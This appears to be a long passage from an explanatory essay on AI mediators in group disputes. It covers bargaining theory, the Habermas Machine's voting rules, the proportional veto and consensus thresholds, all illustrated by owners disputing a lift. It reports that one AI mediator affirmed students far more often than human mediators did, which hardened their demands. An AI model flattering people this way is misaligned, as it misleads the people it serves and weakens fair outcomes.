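- The two values are independent, so a person's own value gives no clue to the other's.
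- Each value could fall anywhere within a known range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both people care only about their average gain, and either can refuse to take part.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

Under these conditions, they proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

A mediator could arrange for each person to receive the entire gain from the deal, so that neither could do better by lying. But he would then have to hand out the same gain twice, and an outsider would have to supply the extra money. If both people's values can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely, the average gain is about 17, so the outsider would have to add that much on average.

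In a game studied by the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson, a buyer and a seller name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 40 asks for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers about 48, so they miss a deal worth 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when values range from 0 to 100, no procedure produces larger total gains on average. Yet the object changes hands only if the buyer values it at least 25 more than the seller does, so about 44% of worthwhile deals fail. These are the deals with the smallest gains, so the two sides still get 84% of the possible total.

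The ground-floor owner is like the seller, and the upper owners together are like the buyer. A more capable AI mediator wouldn't escape the impossibility result, because people would still have a reason to exaggerate. The mediator can get further by changing the conditions. For example, a daylight survey might convince everyone that the ground-floor owner's loss is between 5 and 15. If they also know that the upper owners can spare at least 20, the ranges no longer overlap, and a fixed payment of 17 works without anyone revealing a value. A city grant for accessible buildings would supply outside money. Contingent terms can help too. *Bilateral trading with contingent contracts* (Yoon, 2019) showed that the impossibility no longer holds when the parties can use them.

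A promise of confidentiality makes people more honest, but that may not produce more agreements. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), pairs of people divided 100 points. Each person was secretly strong or weak. If they failed to agree, the total shrank to 70, and a strong player facing a weak one took all of it. Some pairs sent messages about their strength to each other. Others sent them privately to a computer mediator, which used the program that should, in theory, be best at securing agreement.

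Weak players admitted their weakness about 30% of the time to each other and about 60% of the time to the computer mediator. But when strong and weak players were equally common, 55% of pairs reached agreement with the computer's help and 57% without it, although theory had predicted 87.5% with the computer. The computer gave people a reason to be honest partly by sometimes refusing to mediate when a player claimed to be strong. It also kept them unsure about their opponent, which worked only if almost everyone told the truth. A mediator shouldn't rely on a scheme that fails when a few people lie.

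### Projects that need everyone's consent

The problem gets worse with more people. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that go ahead only if everyone agrees. They too assumed that each person's value is private and independent of the others'. Under very mild further conditions, they proved that as the group grows, the chance that it approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero. They also gave an example in which the project fails even though everybody knows it is worthwhile.

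Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains the reasoning with a factory that pollutes a town. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents have to pay it to stop, and each can save money by understating how much the smoke bothers them. In a town of ten people, one such lie might well leave the group short of money. In a town of ten thousand, one person's lie hardly matters but saves that person just as much, so everybody lies. If each resident has the right to clean air, the factory has to pay all of them, and they each exaggerate the harm until the factory can't afford to open.

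These proofs describe what happens as groups become very large, so five owners can probably still find a deal if the gain is large enough. The proofs are more relevant to an AI mediator that seeks unanimous consent from thousands of residents. If those residents can hold out for payment, a project may be good even if it never gets full agreement.

Neeman proposes dividing the right between the residents and the factory. The factory can produce up to a certain level without asking, and the residents can refuse anything above it. A resident might end up paying for cleaner air or being paid to accept more smoke, so exaggerating or understating the harm is risky. If the level is suitable, this can make honest bargaining possible, with a mediator recommending the efficient result. In some cases an arbitrator still has to force people to take part, though Neeman shows that little coercion is needed.

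The building could do something similar by letting the majority install a lift but giving the ground-floor owner a right to silence between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. She could sell some of those hours to her neighbours, and they could sell her some of theirs. This rule would help most if the owners adopted it before anyone wanted a lift.

### How well AI mediators find trades

To suggest a trade, a mediator has to know what each person cares about most. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had 38 students prepare for an imaginary dispute with flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each spent eight to ten minutes with either an AI or a professional mediator. The AI estimated the students' preferences with 36% less error than the professionals did. But the students had little reason to mislead it, because the other flatmates were fictional.

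The AI was also too agreeable. About 37% of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. On a five-point scale, students who talked to the AI afterward rated the issues 0.20 points more important on average, while those who talked to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. The groups were small, but the result makes sense, since someone who has heard that all her demands are reasonable will be less willing to trade any of them. New instructions, which told the AI to validate less and to ask how likely the student was to get what she hoped for, brought the affirmation rate down to 17%.

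Hale and Gratch avoided the problem of hidden priorities by showing the mediator what the priorities were. In their jersey dispute, each of the 164 human sellers divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the buyer's bad review, the seller's bad review and apologies. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3 for getting what they had said they wanted, but got no bonus if either side walked away. The AI buyer always put 57 points on the refund. The average seller put 39 on refusing it and 30 on getting the buyer's review removed. A seller who cared mostly about the review could give the refund in exchange for its removal.

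The AI mediator suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the novices, even though the novices earned more if they helped the two sides find joint gains. Its suggestions were also more specific. A typical novice said both sides would have to compromise, while in one message the AI suggested that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, or keep it for a partial refund, with both sides updating their reviews.

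The sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI stepped in. It didn't fall significantly after the novices stepped in, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings of anger and hardly at all with ratings of fear.

Calmer sellers didn't clearly reach more agreements. Disputes ended in a walkout 47% of the time with the AI, 54% without a mediator and 58% with a novice, but these differences could be due to chance.

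The AI's marginal advantage in joint gains appeared in disputes with more room for trades, where sellers scored significantly more points with the AI than with a novice. Buyers also scored higher with the AI, but the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. So the clearest benefit went to the seller, the only human party, though there is no sign that the buyer did worse as a result. Hale and Gratch counted every walkout as zero points, so some of the advantage may have come from settling more disputes rather than finding better deals. They also left the unmediated disputes out of this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the AI did better than no mediator.

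## How AI mediators combine conflicting views into one proposal

The AI mediator in Hale and Gratch's jersey dispute had to satisfy only two people. A mediator for a larger group can write dozens of drafts in seconds, but needs a rule for choosing one. If four owners like a draft and the fifth hates it, the rule determines how much her dislike counts.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine in the 2024 paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It chooses among its drafts by election and deals with each participant privately, as a human mediator does in a caucus. A group usually has about five members and spends about 15 minutes on each question.

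1. Each person writes an opinion and the reasons for it, typically in about 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate, going by what that person wrote. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person.
4. The system runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It counts the votes by the Schulze method, explained below.
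5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners, the system shows them to the participants, who rank them. The Schulze method picks one.
6. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

An objector can lose at several points in this procedure. The drafting model may never write a statement that meets her objection, the predicting model may predict her preferences wrongly, or the others may outvote her. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement, so the machine's success depends heavily on its predictions and its voting rule.

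### How much weight the minority got

The 2024 experiments had 5,734 participants, all in the UK. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison left out the critique stage.

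The result also provides little evidence about how well the machine represents objectors. Outside raters judged its statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

The critiques did help the minority. To measure this, Tessler and colleagues used a model that converts text into a list of numbers, and worked out where each opinion and each group statement fell on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then treated the group statement as a weighted average:

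statement's position = *w* × minority's position + (1 − *w*) × majority's position

The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight, *w*, in the first round of statements was also 0.29. After the critiques, *w* rose to 0.36. On a scale where the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, the first statement falls at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28, closer to the minority but still on the majority's side.

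This measure is rough, since people's positions on the line correlated only moderately (0.64) with how strongly they said they agreed or disagreed. A position on a single line also can't show whether a particular reason was kept. "Most of us want the lift, though some have doubts" might have the same position as a statement that the shaft would darken someone's flat.

Participants preferred the revisions to the first statements 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate test, they ranked revisions higher when the machine had received their critiques than when it hadn't, so they weren't just favoring a second draft.

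Many participants also changed their minds. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions didn't converge. The majority grew more often (in 29% to 32% of rounds) than the minority (20% to 26%). But these participants were discussing public policy and, unlike the ground-floor owner, could change their minds without personal loss.

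### Four rules and two winners

Suppose an AI mediator has three statements about the lift. Statement A is that the owners should build it and split the cost equally. Statement B is that they should build it but excuse the ground-floor owner from paying. Statement C is that they should not build it. The owners score their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
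| Each of the four upper owners | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ground-floor owner | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Three common rules choose a statement directly from the scores. In the formulas, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the scores that the *n* participants give a statement. The statement with the highest result wins.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, or utilitarian rule | (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n* | 5.8 | 5 | 2.2 | A |
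| Product, or Nash rule | *u*₁ × … × *u*ₙ | 2,401 | 3,125 | 7 | B |
| Lowest score, or Rawlsian rule | min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) | 1 | 5 | 1 | B |

The Schulze method uses only each person's ranking, not the scores. For every pair of statements, it counts *d*(*x*, *y*), the number of people who rank *x* above *y*. Statement A wins because it beats both B and C by 4 to 1, and a statement that beats every other one head to head always wins under Schulze.

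The method is more complicated when majorities go round in a circle. Imagine nine people, of whom four rank the statements A, B, C, three rank them C, A, B, and two rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Schulze looks at chains of victories and rates each chain by its weakest link:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = the largest value, over all chains of victories from *x* to *y*, of the smallest *d* in the chain

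A statement *x* wins if *p*(*x*, *y*) is at least as large as *p*(*y*, *x*) for every rival *y*. The chain from A through B to C has links of 7 and 6, so its strength is 6, while C's victory over A has a strength of 5. A's chain to B is also stronger than B's chain to A, 7 to 5, so A wins.

For the five owners, the rules differ in how much the ground-floor owner's opinion can change the result. Under Schulze, A wins whatever she thinks, as long as the other four rank it first. Under the average, she would have to score B more than 8 points above A to outweigh four neighbours who each prefer A by 2, but the scale allows a gap of only 6.

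The product rule protects her only narrowly. If she gave A a 2 instead of a 1, its product would double to 4,802 and it would win. A would also win, by 16,807 to 15,625, if the building had one more upper owner with the same views as the others. The lowest-score rule protects her much more firmly, since B wins as long as she scores A below 5. But B would also win in a building with a hundred owners enthusiastic about A and one who gave it a 4. The rule therefore comes close to giving every participant a veto over anything they like less than the compromise.

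An earlier version of the Habermas Machine used scores and tried several rules between the average and the lowest score. Economists often write such a range as one formula with an adjustable number, α:

*W* = (average of *u*^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

At α = 0, the formula gives the average. As α approaches 1, it ranks statements as the product does, and at very high values of α it approaches the lowest score. In the lift example, the winner switches from A to B at about α = 0.81. A developer can't determine from the owners' opinions which side of 0.81 to choose.

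Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings because scores assume that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and because scores reward people who exaggerate. If the ground-floor owner tripled all her scores, B would have the highest average. The product rule would still give the same ranking, because tripling her scores triples all three products. Rankings remove this kind of exaggeration by discarding the information that she feels more strongly than her neighbours do.

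In large groups, combining views in stages could also lose a minority's objection. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Suppose 20% of the residents share an objection and sit two to a table. If every table's statement follows its majority, the objection could be missing from all 100 statements before the next stage. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, so the objectors could at least see where their objection was left out.

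### The proportional veto

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that Schulze is the wrong rule for finding common ground because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. The minority weight measured in 2024 was an average, which guarantees nothing to a particular objector. Chooi and colleagues recommend the economist Hervé Moulin's 1981 principle, which gives each coalition blocking power in proportion to its share of the group.

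A coalition *T*, from a group of *n* people, blocks statement *a* if there is a set *S* of other statements such that:

- everyone in *T* prefers every statement in *S* to *a*, and
- *S* makes up more than 1 − |*T*|/*n* of all the statements, where |*T*| is the number of people in the coalition.

The mediator should choose from the proportional veto core, which is the set of statements that no coalition can block. For example, to block a statement, a coalition with 30% of the group must agree that more than 70% of the statements are better.

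With ten people and 100 statements, the numbers work out as follows.

| People in the coalition | Statements they must all prefer | Statements they can block if their rankings are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | the bottom 9 |
| 3 | 71 | the bottom 29 |
| 5 | 51 | the bottom 49 |
| 9 | 11 | the bottom 89 |
| 10 | 1 | all but their favourite |

A lone objector can block only the statements she ranks 92nd or lower, no matter how much the others would harm her.

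The mediator collects a batch of statements, picks a participant at random, and deletes the remaining statement that person likes least, repeating this until one statement is left. Whenever the mediator picks a member of a coalition, that person deletes a statement they like less than the survivor. A large coalition will have deleted many such statements, so too few can rank above the survivor for the coalition to block it. With ten people and 100 statements, participants could instead take turns, with nine of them deleting ten statements each and the tenth deleting nine.

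For a large population and an unlimited supply of possible statements, Chooi and colleagues prove a slightly weaker guarantee. They allow a margin of error, ε, so a coalition can block a statement only if it prefers more than 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε of the statements to it. If the mediator starts with enough drafts, the one that survives can't be blocked, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of failure. The number of drafts needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the population, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

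But the margin removes all protection from a coalition whose share of the group is ε or less. To protect one person in ten, ε has to be below 0.1. If ε and δ are both 0.05, the formula requires about 48,000 drafts. Nobody could read that many, so in practice an AI would have to predict what people would think of them.

Much smaller batches did well in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 people with different backgrounds and rank 100 statements on each of six political topics. They gave each voting rule only the rankings of 20 statements by 20 of the people. They calculated the smallest ε at which no coalition in the full group could block the winner, so 0 is the best possible result. On abortion, a proportional-veto rule averaged 0.0008 and Schulze 0.0108. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, averaged 0.0865, worse than the 0.0609 for a randomly chosen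 statement.

Schulze's figure is also small, so coalitions rarely had much reason to block its winners. The main advantage of the proportional veto is that it guarantees protection even in an unusually divided group. Since one language model played all the voters, their disagreements may have been milder than those of real people.

### Who writes the drafts

The proportional veto wouldn't protect the ground-floor owner in the example with three statements. She is a fifth of the group, so to block A she would have to prefer more than 80% of the statements to it, and B and C are only two thirds. Her four neighbours can block any statement if they all prefer more than 20% of the statements to it. A alone is a third, so they can block both B and C. That leaves A, which also wins under Schulze.

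With 100 drafts, she could block her bottom 19. If 30 of the drafts made her pay a full share, at least 11 of those would remain. Her protection depends on what the drafting model happens to write. A convenor who wanted the lift could have the model produce many versions of A, or add outrageous proposals to use up her vetoes.

The designers of the Habermas Machine chose Schulze partly to avoid this problem. Under Schulze, adding near-copies of a statement doesn't split its vote or, in principle, give it an advantage. Chooi and colleagues reply with a case where that property does harm. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements, which everyone sees as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, Schulze selects it, because the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one would. Under the proportional veto, any coalition of more than 1% of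 the group can block the insult if its members all rank it last.

Schulze is safer when someone may be flooding the list of drafts, while the proportional veto is safer when the list is fair but the majority isn't. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that participants must broadly accept the source of the drafts. One of their suggestions is to pick participants at random and have the model write a draft from each one's point of view. This would prevent the convenor from flooding the list, but four owners who think alike would still supply about 80 of every 100 drafts.

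### Should the mediator aim for consensus?

Several critics think the search for a single agreed statement is itself a mistake. The machine's designers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their account held that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), raises doubts about what kind of agreement people get when an AI generates the consensus. Zaghouani, in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), summarises the argument that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for good discussion, not as its goal. On this reading, the five owners would have to agree on how to argue, for example by giving reasons and answering them, but they wouldn't have to agree about the lift.

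Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that the machine overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private exchange with software, and limits people to supplying opinions and rating statements. He also argues that the system set the political agenda, since a language model generated the questions in the experiments and the designers then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Oleart and Palomo Hernández, in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), argue more broadly against treating technology as the way to fix deliberation.

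The agenda matters a good deal to an objector. If the convenor asks "Should we install a lift?", the ground-floor owner can only support or oppose it. She might offer to swap flats if the question were how to help the fourth-floor owner with the stairs, but the machine's procedure has no step at which she can change the question.

Tessler and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism. A group statement doesn't have to express a single view, and people may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. In their 2026 paper, they give "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as one form common ground can take. They also describe the machine's statements as non-binding proposals that people can criticise, amend or reject. The privacy that Palomo Hernández criticises also protects objectors from pressure by their neighbours.

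These replies show that the machine can report a disagreement, but not that it will. It uses the Schulze method to select the statement that wins the election, so if four owners prefer a statement that leaves out the ground-floor owner's objection, it will choose that one over a fairer statement that includes it. People converge with the machine's help and not by reading one another's opinions, but this finding doesn't settle the dispute either, because convergence is a success only if it was the aim.

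People may also agree to a statement only because it is vague. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents draft and rank statements on behalf of absent users, and a Schulze election picks the winner. The paper used two AI judges to compare ten ways of producing a statement. The judges considered the statements from the site's own method representative of the agents' opinions, but scored them only about 2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored between 3 and 4. One judge found these much less representative than the site's statements, but the other found them nearly as representative, so it is unclear how much being specific reduces representativeness.

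The ground-floor owner might endorse "We should improve access while respecting every resident's comfort", and her neighbours could then treat this as her agreement to the lift. Before counting anyone's endorsement, a mediator should make sure the statement specifies who pays and where the shaft goes.

### Reporting disagreement, or writing several statements

A mediator could give the group several statements instead of one. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes Generative Social Choice, which produces a list of *k* statements for *n* people. A language model writes a statement that a group of *n*/*k* people will like as much as possible. The method sets aside the *n*/*k* people who like it best, then repeats the process with those who remain until it has *k* statements. The aim is to leave no group of that size whose members all prefer the same alternative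 statement to everything on the list.

With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people with similar views can expect a statement that represents them. A lone objector among ten people would need a list of ten statements. So this method helps minorities more than individuals, unless there are as many statements as participants.

Revel and Pénigaud also propose "AI Reflectors," which would report where a group agrees and where its differences can't be reconciled. They warn against using such summaries to make binding decisions. Zaghouani proposes requiring each statement to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming any remaining conflict of values. Participants could see which contributions each clause was based on and challenge any clause that misrepresented them. Those from under-represented groups would be allowed extra challenges. So far this is a design for others to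 test.

For the lift, a report of this kind might read: "All five owners agree that the stairs are hard for the fourth-floor owner. Four want a lift and would pay for it. The ground-floor owner objects because she would lose light and quiet and have to pay 20,000." This is more useful to her than a statement everyone can sign, because her neighbours can't later say they didn't know her objections. The report still doesn't tell the owners whether to build the lift. A mediator could write the report before looking for a proposal, so that the disagreements stay on record.

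### Losses, rights and mistaken predictions

Even a well-chosen rule can treat an objector badly, because it works only with the scores or rankings it receives. Moving from statement A to statement B saves the ground-floor owner 20 and costs her neighbours a total of 20, or 5 each on average, so in money the two statements are equally good for the building as a whole. On the seven-point scale, her 20 becomes four points, while her neighbours' 5 becomes two points each, or eight in total. The scale understates the largest loss relative to the smaller ones, so A wins on the average. Rankings understate it further, since the gap between first and second place looks the same whether it represents 20 or almost nothing. Asking for amounts of money instead would again tempt participants to exaggerate.

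None of these rules accounts for rights either. Suppose ten people share a house, and nine of them want a security camera in the tenth person's bedroom. The Schulze method would choose a draft with the camera. If 20 of 100 drafts included it, the proportional veto would let her block only nine of them. The lowest-score rule might well protect her, but it would do the same for someone who gave a draft a 1 because of the colour of the front door. A score of 1 can't show whether a proposal violates someone's rights or merely annoys them. People therefore have to decide beforehand which rights count, and the mediator has to remove drafts that violate those rights before any vote, much as Stulberg's conditions prevent anyone from permanently signing away a basic freedom.

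The last weakness is that the protective rules depend on accurate predictions about the person they are supposed to protect, who may also be the hardest to predict. If the model wrongly treats the ground-floor owner as thinking like her neighbours, it will predict scores of 7, 5 and 1 for her. A then wins under the product and lowest-score rules too, and she gets no more protection than under Schulze.

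This kind of error is plausible. The Habermas Machine was trained on data from 2,110 people on a British crowdsourcing site, and people over 65 were under-represented. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be less accurate for people unlike those in the training data, people who struggle to put their views into words, and people who don't write standard English. An elderly ground-floor owner could belong to all three groups.

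Other systems also tend towards typical opinions. Chooi and colleagues asked a language model to write its own common-ground statement on abortion, given only the topic. The statement was good for a mixed population, with an average ε of 0.0103, but much worse for a population of simulated conservatives, at 0.2775. Giving the model descriptions of the voters cut this to 0.1065, still far worse than the 0.0013 that the proportional veto achieved by using their rankings. On the HABERMOLT site, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

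Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the machine's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes, and asking clarifying questions when its predictions are uncertain. People may not make these corrections, since Low and colleagues found that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion that their agent submitted. But those users were mostly absent and had little at stake, and someone about to lose her daylight would probably look more carefully.

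In a group of five, the mediator hardly needs predictions. It can use them to cut a long list of drafts to a handful, and then ask the owners to rank those. But if the model's predictions about the ground-floor owner are wrong, the cut may remove every draft that suits her, so the mediator should let her add one draft of her own to the final list.

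## Going ahead without a participant's agreement

The ground-floor owner may still refuse a proposal, however well a mediator redrafts it. Her neighbours must then either give up the lift or go ahead without her agreement.

### Five degrees of sidelining

Sidelining a participant can range from noting her doubts in the minutes to shutting her out of the meeting. These measures differ in how much they limit her voice in the discussion, her vote, her veto, her freedom to leave and her ability to appeal.

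| | Voice | Vote | Veto | Exit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissent | Yes, in writing | Yes | She chooses not to use it | Yes | Yes |
| Standing aside | Yes | She withholds it | She chooses not to use it | Yes, and she can skip the work | Yes |
| Being outvoted | Yes | Yes, but she loses | No | If she can afford to go | If the rules provide one |
| Exclusion from drafting | Only once a text exists | Yes, on other people's text | Only if the rules give her one | If she can afford to go | If the rules provide one |
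| Removal | No | No | No | The others force it on her | She should keep this |

*Consensus Decision Making*, a Seeds for Change guide for cooperatives and campaign groups, describes the two mildest forms of objection. Someone with reservations lets a proposal pass and may even help to carry it out. Someone who stands aside also lets it pass, but takes no part in the work. A mediator can offer an objector these options but mustn't choose one for her. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, warns against mistaking exhaustion for consent. (The IETF is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet.) People who still think a proposal is deeply flawed may say "Forget it, do what you want", but their objection remains open. An AI that scans a chat for agreement could easily count that remark as a yes.

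Standing aside suits groups whose decisions mostly affect the people who carry them out. A campaigner who stands aside from a protest can stay at home, but the ground-floor owner would still have a shaft outside her window. The nearest equivalent is to excuse her from paying her share of 20, which would cut her loss from 30 to 10. If her neighbours record that she stood aside but still bill her, they have in fact outvoted her.

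Being excluded from drafting is often worse than losing a vote, because someone who loses a vote may still have helped shape the text. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* recommends that a drafting subcommittee include members of every main group with a stake, and that all participants see a written draft before anyone asks them to support it. An AI mediator can exclude an objector from drafting by accident, as the summary tool did in Weinberg's transit example.

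### The case against an unconditional veto

The best argument for a veto is that nobody can ignore the person who holds it. Seeds for Change calls the veto a safety net that a group may rarely use but that makes everyone look for solutions from the start. Without a veto, the upper owners could attend the mediation without looking for a solution and then settle the matter by vote.

But if a single refusal can block the lift, all five owners have a veto, including the four who gain. The third-floor owner could refuse to sign until the others gave him the best parking space. *A Short Guide to Consensus Building* calls this blackmail, meaning outrageous demands unrelated to the issue. Each owner also has a reason to sign last, because by then the others have spent months on the plan and need only one more signature.

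A veto also favours whoever likes things as they are. Seeds for Change points out that one resistant person can block a change, while the existing arrangement continues without anyone's approval, however unhappy it makes some members. If the ground-floor owner vetoes the lift, the fourth-floor owner has to keep using the stairs, whether or not they agree.

Unanimity also gets harder as groups grow, even if nobody is bargaining. Suppose each person independently has a 2% chance of refusing whatever the mediator proposes. Everyone will then agree 90% of the time in a group of five, 45% in a group of 40, and 13% in a group of 100.

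### The 90% threshold

*A Short Guide to Consensus Building* tries to protect objectors without giving them an unconditional veto. Its procedure runs as follows.

1. At the outset, the group decides what will count as agreement and how long it has to get there. Everyone signs the ground rules.
2. Until the deadline, the group seeks unanimity. It can use straw polls to see how close it is, but nobody's answer commits them.
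3. Before the final decision, the group asks anyone who can't live with the proposal to suggest a change. The change must make it acceptable to them without making it less attractive to anyone who already supports it.
4. If that fails, the group settles for overwhelming support. The manual gives no exact figure, but advises that a claim of consensus would be very hard to make with fewer than 90% in agreement.

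The first step works best before anyone has suggested a lift, when the owners don't know who will object next and so all have a reason to choose a fair rule. Once a lift has been proposed, the ground-floor owner will want unanimity and the others will want a majority vote. A mediator who arrives at that point should use the building's existing rules, because inventing a threshold would mean choosing which side wins.

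The last request to the holdout rules out any payment from her neighbours, so it is fair as a final request only if the mediator has already explored changes that would require the others to give something up.

The threshold itself works very differently in small and large groups.

| People in the group | Objectors a 75% rule can override | Objectors an 80% rule can override | Objectors a 90% rule can override |
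|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 10 |

A 90% threshold amounts to unanimity in any group smaller than ten. In a group of five, one objector is 20%, so the ground-floor owner and each of her four neighbours have the veto that the procedure was supposed to deny her.

In a bigger building, the threshold may not protect her at all. If four of 40 owners live on the ground floor and would each lose 30, the other 36 are exactly 90% of the group and can override them. Each of the four would lose as much as the ground-floor owner in the small building, but the threshold depends only on how many people object, not on how much they lose.

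A small group could let the majority decide but require it to compensate anyone the decision harms. Governments commonly do this when they take land for a road. The owner can't refuse but is entitled to compensation. Under a similar rule, four owners could approve the lift over the fifth's refusal, but they would have to excuse her from paying for it and give her 10 for the lost light and quiet. This would stop her from demanding most of the gain in return for her agreement, while still covering her loss. Somebody independent would have to estimate that loss, and might underestimate how much she values her daylight. The rule also wouldn't help someone who objects on principle and doesn't want the money.

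### How consensus groups handle a block

When a member blocks a proposal, consensus groups normally go back to the discussion and look for an amendment or a new idea. They differ on what to do if that fails.

| Rule | What the objector has to do | Who can override the block |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional block | State a fundamental objection | Nobody |
| Limited grounds | Show that the proposal goes against the group's aims | The group, if it rejects her grounds |
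| Duty to help | Work with supporters on an alternative | A large majority, if no alternative emerges |
| Willingness to leave | Be ready to leave if the proposal goes ahead | The group, at the price of losing her |
| Rough consensus | Give a reason that others can examine | The chair, subject to appeal |

Limiting the grounds on which a participant can block a decision is a version of Butler's principled-objection test, which the ground-floor owner would probably fail. In Seeds for Change's example, a member of a peace group could block a donation from an arms manufacturer but not one from a tobacco company.

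N Street Cohousing, a community in California, uses the duty to help. Anyone who blocks a proposal must organise a series of meetings with one or two of its supporters to write a new one. If they can't, the original goes to a vote and needs 75% to pass. In 25 years this happened only twice, with two meetings each time. That is encouraging, but the account comes from an article arguing against unanimity, and the residents chose to live together. Some members may also have kept quiet because they expected to lose the vote. Among the five owners, the four upper owners have 80% of the votes, so they could sit through the meetings and then pass their original proposal. Seeds for Change says a duty like this is hardest on people with health problems or caring responsibilities. An AI mediator could make it easier by working on alternatives with the objector in writing, whenever she has time.

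Under rough consensus, the IETF's method, a person who simply keeps saying no can't stop the process. But the group must address every objection, even those it doesn't accommodate. Resnick imagines 100 people supporting a protocol while five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. If the group has seriously considered the point and has a good reason to go ahead, the chair can declare rough consensus. The chair must explain the decision to the objector, who can appeal. W3C, which sets standards for the web, similarly distinguishes "resolving" an objection, which means finding a solution that nobody objects to, from "deciding" it, which means ruling whether to sustain or overrule it.

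An AI mediator could usefully adopt the duty to answer objections. Before the owners vote, it could list the ground-floor owner's objections beside her neighbours' replies, so that everyone would notice if "the shaft will darken my kitchen" had no reply. The permission to go ahead afterwards is harder to justify in her case. When the chair overrules an engineer, the engineer has usually lost an argument about which design is better, but the ground-floor owner could get a full and honest answer ("we know, and we think it's worth it") and still be 30 worse off.

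Resnick also rejects "horse-trading", in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals. In engineering this leaves two flaws in the product. A trade over the lift needn't have that drawback, because she objects to the burden on her, which a payment or a better position for the shaft can reduce.

### Grounds for removal

Removing the ground-floor owner from the mediation goes further than outvoting her on one question, because she loses her say in every later one. Mediation standards give little support for removing a party. The 2005 Model Standards of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution tell mediators to take "appropriate steps" if someone is using the mediation to further a crime, if they learn of domestic abuse or violence between the parties, or if anyone's conduct, including the mediator's own, jeopardises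 a proper process. The standards name postponing, withdrawing and terminating, which all stop the mediation for everybody. They don't mention expelling one party and carrying on with the rest. If a party has trouble understanding or taking part, the mediator should look for adjustments that would let them continue.

Restorative justice facilitators deal with much more dangerous situations, and they rarely stop either. Shapland, Buchan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating risk in restorative justice*, interviewed 30 experienced facilitators in 11 European jurisdictions. Half had handled homicide cases and 20 had handled sexual assaults. They sometimes judged a case too risky, but usually not because of the type of offence. They stopped if the offender denied responsibility, if someone used threats or coercion, or if a participant couldn't communicate, for instance because of mental illness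 or drug use. Since such a condition may improve, they might pause the process instead of abandoning it. Some also weighed the risk of not going ahead, which can leave a victim's questions unanswered.

The interviews may understate how often things go wrong, because the researchers found these facilitators through their own contacts and the facilitators were judging their own work. Even so, if people can sit down together after a homicide, a mediator should seldom need to remove anyone from a discussion about a lift.

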